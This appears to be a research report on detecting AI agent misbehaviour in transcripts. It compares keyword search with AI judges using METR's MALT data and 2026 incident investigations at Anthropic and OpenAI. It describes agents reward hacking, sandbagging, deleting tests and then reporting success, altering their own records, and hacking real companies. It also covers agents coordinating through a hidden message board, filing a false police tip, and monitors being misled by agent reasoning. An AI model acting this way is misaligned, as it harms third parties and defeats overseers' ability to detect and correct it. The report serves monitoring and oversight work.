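METR (2025) built MALT, the main public collection of labelled agent transcripts, to test the judges it uses in its own evaluations. It holds 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks:

| Type of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Misbehaved or behaved oddly without a prompt to do so | 171 |
| Told to misbehave by a system prompt | 1,505 |
| Reviewed and judged harmless | 1,014 |
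| Presumed harmless, not reviewed | 8,229 |

The 171 natural cases include 103 of reward hacking, which METR defines as trying to bypass or ignore the task's constraints. METR found these by investigating anomalous scores, having models classify some transcripts, and searching for keywords such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack", "patch" and "fast path". People then reviewed every case.

Recall on MALT is therefore the share of these already discovered cases that a judge finds. An agent that cheated silently and got an ordinary score was less likely to be included. A keyword search would have an unfair advantage on MALT, because keywords helped to choose the cases. METR doesn't say how many of the 103 came from each method. Recognising new kinds of silent cheating would not raise a judge's recall.

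METR's own figures suggest that its search missed many cases. METR estimates that 6% of the presumed harmless runs, or about 490, have the wrong label. If all of these contain natural behaviour that nobody labelled, the search found 171 of roughly 660 natural cases, or about a quarter. This estimate is very loose, and the missed runs may contain mostly minor conduct that MALT also labels, such as guessing an answer by brute force. METR tests its judges only on the reviewed runs, so these errors don't affect the scores below.

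### Detection at a 5% false-positive rate

METR's judges read each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk to provide the task context. They scored each transcript from 0 to 10. METR reports results at a false-positive rate of 5% because its staff could check roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives the more exact figures for the rerun.

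| Recall at 5% false positives | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| METR's best judges, 2025 | 87% | 78% |
| Rerun, 2026 | about 98% | 71% to 81% |

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could. OpenTools reports the 98% for GPT-5, which was also METR's best judge overall, so the rise in reward-hacking detection doesn't show that newer models are better judges. The rerun may have used different transcripts, because METR publishes only about two thirds of MALT. With 103 cases of reward hacking, chance could also move a recall of 87% by several points in either direction.

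Some of the missed cases were obvious. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, replaced the grader's clock with one that showed a thousandth of the real time, and described the trick in a code comment. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. A regular expression such as `time\.time *=` would have caught this with few false alarms, because legitimate programs rarely overwrite the system clock. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, its judges also missed a few obvious cases that METR found by other methods. Such misses are a good reason to run patterns alongside a judge, even if the judge finds more overall.

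Hall and Thompson conclude that judges are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not good enough when an auditor has to catch nearly every case. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. At a 5% false-positive rate and near-perfect recall, this implies misbehaviour in about 3% of runs. Serious incidents are usually much rarer, so precision would be far lower for them.

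A stricter threshold could reduce the false alarms, but MALT is too small to show by how much. Even if a judge flagged none of the 1,014 reviewed harmless runs, its actual false-positive rate could be 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms in a million transcripts. Judges also mostly gave scores of 0 or 10, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

### Judges that refuse to read

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts in the rerun. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

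Zhang and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic's safety filter rejected 15 of the 347 requests in their tuned set-up, apparently because of harmful content in the runs. One task asked for screenshots "silently" every few seconds. The filter still rejected the request after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions, but accepted it once they removed "silently".

The researchers counted every rejection as a detection, and 14 of the 59 detections depend on this alone. Without those 14, recall would be at least 55.6% instead of 72.8%. For the judge that read every action, it would be at least 64.2% instead of 81.5%. These are lower limits because the audit stopped at a rejection, and the judge might have flagged later actions.

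Counting rejections as detections makes sense for a system that blocks an agent while it works. Rejections were also informative here, since 14 of the 15 runs with one were unsafe. An auditor searching old transcripts should give the rejected ones to a person or another model. The main risk is that software records a rejection as "nothing found", because the transcripts most likely to be rejected are those the auditor most wants to see. A pattern search avoids this risk because it doesn't reject transcripts.

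### Judges that look for flawed tests

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* used judges to look for faults in the tests themselves. Some faults, such as a solution left where the agent can read it, also lead to cheating. The judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts with the same prompts, and five people checked samples of both flagged and unflagged transcripts.

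| Flaw | Recall, GPT-5.4 | Recall, Sonnet 4.6 | Recall, flagged by either | Precision, flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% | 37% |
| The answer was easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% | 58% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 45% | 61% | 30% |
| The agent's tools failed | 74% | 17% | 78% | 15% |

These figures show what a judge misses better than MALT's do, because people also read transcripts that neither judge had flagged. The researchers weighted each transcript by how many similar ones it represented. GPT-5.4 found 52 of the 62 transcripts in which the agent could see the answer, a recall of 84%, but weighting lowered this to 70%. The samples were small, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's recall on tool failures is wide, from 42% to 100%. The reviewers could also see the judges' output, which may have made them more likely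 to agree with it.

Many errors came from missing context. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark where agents reproduce published research, installing software is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported the missing packages as a fault. In a customer service test, it treated an order number that came up in the conversation as a leaked answer. A search for "command not found" would find many tool failures with little compute, but it also couldn't distinguish intended difficulties from faults.

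The right context can make misbehaviour much easier for a model to detect. An agent fixing a bug in the web framework Django found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments. GPT-5.4 was given the official solution for comparison and detected that the agent's fix matched it almost exactly. In the Hodoscope study, Claude Opus 4.6 had no such solution to compare against and classified a similar look through the history as routine.

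CAISI (2025) also gave its judges the known solutions when it searched for cheating. Three judge models read each transcript, along with a list of known kinds of cheating and examples of what to include and exclude. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average score of at least 5. On Cybench, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved an exercise with an answer from the internet, and one in which o3 had. CAISI estimates that at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified were solved by cheating.

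Averaging the judges' scores reduces false alarms but can discard a real case that only one judge recognises. If one judge gives a 10 and the other two find nothing, which counts as zero, the average is 3.3 and the case doesn't appear in the results. In the table above, accepting a flag from either judge gave the highest recall, or tied for it, on every flaw. That rule is better than an average for a search that must not miss a serious episode, if people have time to check the extra flags.

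### How close these tests come to a comparison

The tests differ in how they used keywords, and all of them have far more positive cases than a developer's ordinary records would.

| Test | Role of keywords or rules | Share of transcripts with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, refusals | Tried first, never scored | At least half |
| Zhang and colleagues, unsafe actions | Filter in front of the judge | 54% |
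| METR, reward hacking | Helped to find the labelled cases | About 9% |
| METR, sandbagging | None reported | About 60% |
| *Automated Transcript Analysis*, flaws | None | Roughly 3% to 20% |

The 54% to 60% shares come from the published counts, and the last row from the published recall and precision. The filter experiment is the most useful for choosing a method, because it shows what rules lose when a judge makes the final decision. It didn't include rules without a judge, so it can't show how well a pure pattern search would work.

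The only direct comparison is the *TraceDance* test described earlier, in which a keyword filter beat a small model on a fixed budget. With an unlimited budget, the model might well have found more. A proper comparison would need people to read a random sample of transcripts in full, without help from either method. If misconduct is rare, that sample would have to be enormous to include enough real episodes to measure recall.

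### Very long transcripts

Many agent runs are too long for a judge to read at once. Dubois and colleagues advise splitting them because of the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models overlook material in the middle of a long text. They list how fast judges get worse with length as an open question. METR's results don't answer it, because its judges only saw chunks.

Splitting a transcript creates more chances for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless chunks, and one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole run, then a harmless run of k chunks has a false-positive rate of

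1 − (1 − f)ᵏ,

assuming that the errors are independent. With f at 0.1%, this gives:

| Chunks in the run | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Errors within a run are probably related, since a judge that misinterprets the task will make the same mistake on many chunks. That would make the increase smaller, but a judge with a very low false-positive rate on short runs can still be unusable on long ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis* cites evaluations that use 100 million to a billion tokens per task. Even if most of that is repeated context, such runs could fill hundreds of chunks.

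A judge can also miss an episode when its parts fall into different chunks. An agent might read a password near the start and use it a thousand steps later, and each step could look ordinary alone. Repeating the opening messages, as METR does, gives the judge the rules but not the step where the agent read the password. The sequence rules that Zhang and colleagues use can connect two distant events with little computation, if someone has anticipated the combination. Their judge receives only the task description and a fixed number of recent records, which may still leave out the earlier event.

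The reviewers of flawed benchmarks also found long transcripts with a lot of code difficult to grade. They may have missed some of the same violations as the judges, and leaving those out of the labels would inflate the judges' measured recall.

### Violations spread over several transcripts

Some misconduct doesn't show in any single transcript. METR points out that a model that sandbags skilfully may look like a weaker model, so an auditor has to compare its results across tasks.

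Suppose a model could solve 300 of 500 hacking exercises but deliberately fails 60 of those 300. The auditor sees 240 solved exercises and 260 failures. If the deliberate failures look like honest mistakes, neither a keyword search nor a judge that reads one transcript at a time can detect them. The auditor can instead compare the result with the model's success rate on another 500 exercises of the same difficulty, where it has no reason to hold back. If it solves 60% of those, its 48% on the first set is suspicious, because the gap of 12 percentage points is nearly four times its standard error. However, the comparison doesn't identify the 60 transcripts, and an innocent cause, such as a broken tool, could produce the same gap.

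Scores and other metadata can provide a separate way to search for misbehaviour. METR found some of its examples of reward hacking by following up anomalous scores. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, and at models that solve hard tasks while failing easy ones.

In other cases, a harmful project is spread across several transcripts. One agent might save a program in a shared folder, for example, and another might run it later. Stein, Brown and colleagues built Meerkat for such cases (*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, 2026). Meerkat clusters the transcripts and has an agent explore them. The researchers compare it with judges that read one transcript at a time and so can't combine evidence from several transcripts, as Meerkat's agent can. But clustering by content may separate the parts of a project, since the agent that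 saves the program and the agent that runs it can be working on quite different tasks.

Keyword search is useful here once the auditor has a lead. Searching for the name of the shared program, an account name or a network address will find every transcript that contains it, however different the transcripts are otherwise. An auditor could use a judge or an exploring agent to find the first suspicious run, then search the whole collection for exact strings from that run.

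### Staged and natural misbehaviour

Nearly all of MALT's sandbagging is staged. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was following instructions, so METR had another model edit out these mentions. In one run, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". A search for "sabotage" would find that run. METR searched its existing runs for natural sandbagging and found none of the severe kinds, so nobody knows whether the 78% recall would hold for a model that underperformed without being told to.

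The judges depended on such statements. When METR hid the reasoning from them, they became clearly worse at detecting sandbagging but remained about as good at detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. The reward-hacking result is uncertain because only a few of those runs had visible reasoning. METR also had a model rewrite the reasoning to make it shorter, vaguer or partly in other languages, and the judges did about as well as with the original. An English keyword search would presumably miss many matches in text that switches to Japanese and Russian.

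Staged runs can also fail to produce misbehaviour. For *Automated Transcript Analysis*, the researchers gave agents the correct solution to see how they would misuse it. Many agents ignored it and did the work honestly, sometimes submitting solutions of their own that failed. The judges flagged nearly every run in which the agent was told to reveal that it had the answer, but the researchers considered those runs much less realistic. They used staged runs only to develop the judges and left them out of the final scores.

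Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes the compromise of inserting failures, such as exposed passwords or unwanted deletions, into genuine coding sessions. This keeps the surrounding work realistic, though the researchers still decide what the failures look like. Across 2,904 runs, some judges consistently scored more harshly than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give severe scores, while Claude Sonnet and Opus models gave milder ones. An auditor who switches judges but keeps the old threshold may therefore get many more or far fewer flags, even if the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

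Natural misbehaviour is sometimes poorly hidden. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026), of the research lab Transluce, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of them and of evading oversight in another 2% or so. One agent that had to convert a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, mentioned this in its reasoning, and then reported "Integration Tests Converted ✅". A judge that compares the reasoning with the final report can catch this. A search for "removed" would also match it, but would match a great many honest edits too. If the developer hadn't kept the reasoning, both methods would have to work from the deletion itself.

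People still read transcripts when the result matters enough. UK AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated in them without being caught. Manual review gives the institute better grounds for that belief than a judge's score would.

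## Searches made after real incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to search their records for agents that had attacked real companies. The transcripts were unlabelled, and nobody knew how many incidents they contained. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four serious incidents now known. The transcripts that OpenAI first selected for outside investigators held only about 30% of the activity under investigation, but a later search for one distinctive string captured nearly all of it. Models that read the transcripts sometimes accepted the suspect agent's account of what it was doing.

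### Anthropic's first search

Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A review that sampled a tenth of all runs would have at most a 10% chance of catching an incident confined to one run.

On July 23, Anthropic began a fuller review of 141,006 runs of hacking exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in six runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude then broke into the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic initially reached hadn't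 noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents explore the records. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

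Anthropic's description does not make clear whether the agents overlooked these transcripts among the 141,006 or the collection never included them. Agents that were better at reading transcripts would solve only the first problem. An auditor can check for missing transcripts by comparing the number of runs searched for each evaluation with the number in the developer's billing or scheduling records.

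### Scanning 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many non-hacking evaluations, training runs and the logs of subagents. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged (1.9%) to Claude for review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

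The scan looked for connections because an agent can't break into a company over the internet without connecting to it, even if the agent calls the attack an exercise or a simulation. Searching for "hack" or "exploit" would have been much less useful, because honest runs of a hacking exercise are full of those words.

As in any two-stage search, Claude couldn't find an incident that the filter had rejected. A transcript may contain no address even though the agent went online, for example if the agent ran a script that read its target from a file. But at the prices assumed earlier, the filter cut the cost of having a strong model read the transcripts from $48 million to about $0.9 million.

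The reading stage was still difficult. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, about one in every 1.3 million transcripts Claude received, and each run contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If Claude wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, people would have had about 920 false alarms to check. Anthropic's summary of the scan doesn't give the number of flags or explain how people checked them.

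### What finding the same four incidents proves

If the four incidents were a random sample of all the serious incidents in the collection, finding all four would show with 95% confidence that the scan's recall was at least 47%, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Counting the seven runs instead of the four incidents would raise this minimum to 65%, but four of those runs attacked the same company in the same exercise, so they are hardly independent tests.

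However, all four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, after the same kind of configuration mistake, and Anthropic knew about them before it began the larger scan, so they weren't a random sample. Finding them again shows that the scan works on incidents of this kind. The check was useful because missing them would have meant the scan was broken, but it provides little evidence about how well the scan finds incidents that look different.

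In its description of the scan, Anthropic does not mention sampling the 472 million transcripts that the filter rejected. Biomet did sample what its keywords had discarded. But these incidents are so rare that Anthropic would learn almost nothing from a random sample about how many the filter had missed.

A sample could, however, show how well the filter detects internet access. Suppose reviewers checked 3,000 rejects and found that none of the agents had gone online. They could then be 95% confident that at most about 470,000 of all the rejected transcripts involved internet access. If all 9.2 million transcripts that passed the filter involved access, the filter's recall for access would be at least 95%. If only a tenth did, because a web address can appear without a connection, recall would be at least 66%. The check would be fairly quick, because reviewers would only have to establish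 whether a connection succeeded.

### The false police tip

The scan's result is also limited to incidents of "similar or worse severity". On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in a form and claimed to have seen someone who matched a description, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic discovered this on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7.

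The public accounts don't establish what kind of search found the tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) mentions only an internal review, which found four types of incident:

- exploiting basic coding flaws
- submitting forms on websites
- bypassing requirements for tokens or fees
- using short web addresses to get around other limits

Anthropic described these incidents as significantly less severe than the earlier ones, so they don't contradict the result of the larger scan. Anthropic had published that result on September 9, only 19 days before it discovered the tip. But the incidents do show that Claude had done other troubling things online, which the result had not ruled out.

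The tip would be hard to find with either method. It contains no suspicious command, and it begins "I may have information regarding this case", as an honest tip might. A pattern that matches form submissions would also match every harmless form. A judge would have to recognise that the website was real and that Claude had witnessed nothing. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms, so a judge that looked only for broken rules might not have flagged the tip.

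The police couldn't have helped an auditor either. Their system had marked the tip as spam, and they learned about it from Anthropic.

### OpenAI's 285 transcripts, then 1,196

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal server that supplied software packages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

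On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as the Hugging Face domain, the vulnerabilities the agents had used and the location of the message board. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied the ExploitGym runs from July 7 to 13 that matched a single pattern:

```
github-remote-cache/zz
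```

The first part of the pattern is the name of the storage area that agents used as a message board. Agents began their messages with "zz", probably because the tool they used to read the board sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order. The pattern matched 1,196 transcripts. It worked well because agents normally had to use this string to read or write a message. Nobody would have put it on a list of suspicious terms beforehand, so it became useful only after someone had found the board.

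The choice of string can't fully explain why the second search found so many more transcripts, because OpenAI's original indicators already included the board's location. If OpenAI had kept every run that matched any indicator, the first set should have contained nearly all of the 1,196 transcripts in the second. OpenAI may have required several indicators at once, searched fewer runs or passed on only some of the matches. The lawyers in the BART case missed many documents by requiring several terms together. The two sets combined contained about 1,300 transcripts, so roughly 100 of the original 285 were not among the 1,196.

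### Tracing messages back to transcripts

The investigators could estimate how much was missing from the transcripts because they had a separate copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They drew messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The share it could trace is an estimate of how complete the transcripts are. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

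| Transcripts searched | Messages sampled | Traced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| About 285 | The same 15, searched again by OpenAI | 6 (40%) | 16% to 68% |
| About 285 | About 300 about the attack, traced by OpenAI | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 | 100 of any kind | 93 (93%) | 86% to 97% |

OpenAI's second attempt at the same 15 showed that the tracing had missed some messages. OpenAI's larger check therefore suggested coverage of roughly 30%, compared with the 25% it traced directly.

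With the larger set, the investigators also attributed six of the remaining seven messages to agents whose transcripts they had, though they didn't find the exact actions. In several cases the transcript had ended early or lost part of its contents. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts record only a bit over 90% of it. The sample is small, but it provides an estimate of coverage, which can't be obtained by finding known incidents again.

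However, the estimate is for messages, not agents. An agent that wrote 1,000 messages is 1,000 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that wrote a single message. If the set lacked 100 agents that had written five messages each, those 500 messages would be about 0.7% of the total, and a random sample of 100 messages would contain none of them about half the time. To find every participant, an auditor could instead list the names on the board and look for a transcript for each.

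### What the pattern could not match

The investigators sampled only the main board, so the 93% doesn't cover communication elsewhere. Agents also communicated through another storage area on the same server, descriptive fields attached to stored files, made-up page names and outside services. Another board, in a different place, had started about five hours before the main one. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on the package server, and the investigators' scans suggest that communication outside the server was also a small minority.

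Learned search helped find these other channels. The investigators had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read every transcript for signs of communication outside the main board. It found several channels but missed the descriptive fields, which turned up in a separate search for agents deleting messages. Asking several overlapping questions can therefore find cases that one question misses.

The investigators also checked the entries on the board itself that the "zz" pattern had rejected. The storage area held about 20 million entries, of which only 1.2 million began with "zz". With help from an OpenAI researcher, they examined a sample of the rest and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. They estimate, though, that more than 90% of these entries came from agents cheating on hacking tasks, which would make them relevant to a search for misconduct.

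Patterns did much worse when the meaning of a message depended on what had caused it. One group of patterns looked for signals that agents had set up to go off when the scoring program ran. It matched 351 entries, but the investigators expect that most were false positives, because agents often set off the signals by accident and the text looked the same either way.

### Readers who adopt the suspect's view

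Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 of API credits and produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

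The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The agent that analysed this run didn't make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second analysing agent thought the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent in the run had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on it.

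GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Using a judge from another developer avoids having a model review its own conduct, but that judge can still be too trusting.

Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested whether its monitors would have caught its first three incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, while repeatedly writing that its environment was a simulation. Anthropic's offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge and then applied a second filter. The company also tested two kinds of classifier that normally block dangerous actions as they happen.

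| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with the agent's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% | Incident flagged |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Incident probably missed |
| Coding-tool classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Hacking classifiers | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |

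Anthropic concludes that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. Removing the reasoning fixed this. In the research model's run, however, the monitor needed the reasoning, because the agent had written there about the harm it was causing. An auditor could therefore run a judge on each transcript with and without the reasoning, and check anything flagged in either run. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports other research in which monitoring failed when the agent's reasoning was the main clue.

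The hacking classifiers gave steady results, but that doesn't make them good for searching these records. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably to the instructions' description of an offensive hacking exercise, so they would also flag honest runs of the same exercises. The coding-tool classifier had the opposite problem with the research model. It was instructed not to block the intended activities of a hacking exercise, and this attack looked unusually like such an exercise.

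People can also be too ready to believe what an agent writes. In July, Anthropic said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude had said. In one of its later tests, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. This suggests that an auditor could give a judge the tool output without the agent's commentary.

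A correct flag doesn't help if the person who checks it rejects it. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. Reviewers in the Mallinckrodt study similarly lost relevant documents by wrongly rejecting them.

### Records that agents can alter

Keyword search and learned search both rely on the transcript being an accurate record of what happened. In at least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), agents had altered part of the record. The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than people.

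The true number is probably higher than 96, because the sweep that found those transcripts missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators' earlier sweep for deception hadn't picked up any of the alterations. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler changes and found none, but a good enough alteration might leave no sign in the transcript.

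Transcripts also have gaps for ordinary reasons. Resets of the working environments erased an estimated 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board, and some transcripts ended early. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In a test against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An error that large could lead an auditor to match a transcript to the wrong entry in a network log.

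In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that auditors should treat transcripts as untrusted input, and that developers should protect the systems that record and display them. He also says that current agents still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence. In one case he cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes. As far as the evidence shows, OpenAI's investigators initially missed far more from lacking the right transcripts than from agents altering them.

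Network logs kept outside the agent's reach would help with both problems. With a complete log of outgoing connections, an auditor could send every run that had reached the internet to a judge instead of relying on a pattern to find those runs. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluations and who was responsible for reviewing them.

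### Results without a known total

When a later search finds something that an earlier one missed, it sets an upper limit on the earlier search's recall:

recall ≤ incidents the earlier search found / all incidents known now.

For Anthropic's first search, the limit is three out of four, or 75%, and it will fall further if more incidents of the same kind come to light. The limit for the scan of 481 million transcripts is still 100%, but only because nobody has reported a serious incident that it missed. A developer that doesn't search again won't find the incidents it missed, so it can't lower its own limit.

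Capture–recapture doesn't help here because the two searches were far from independent. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it checked the larger scan's results. The method would give an estimated total of four, as if no incidents were missing.

These investigations can't show whether keyword search or learned search is better. Anthropic's agentic search and its pattern scan covered different collections, and the scan used Claude in its second stage. OpenAI used a pattern to select transcripts and then a model to read them. Neither company has published a comparison of the two methods on the same records.

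OpenAI's records also go back further than the outside investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13, with nearly all the transcripts dating from July 7 or later. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the 93% coverage figure doesn't apply to those earlier months. The investigation also didn't cover OpenAI's own search methods.

Some searches have found no incidents. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It didn't describe the scan or estimate its recall. Anthropic ran monitors over recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, though models had made use of several configuration mistakes.

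How reassuring such a result is depends on the search's recall. If a search has recall r and there are k incidents, each with the same independent chance of detection, then the chance of finding none is (1 − r)ᵏ:

| Recall | Chance of finding nothing if there is one incident | If there are four |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 25% | 0.4% |

If a search with 50% recall finds nothing, that is good evidence that there weren't four incidents but weak evidence that there wasn't one. The evidence against four is weaker if the incidents resemble one another or are in the same part of the records. If all four had been in the transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed, it would have found none of them.
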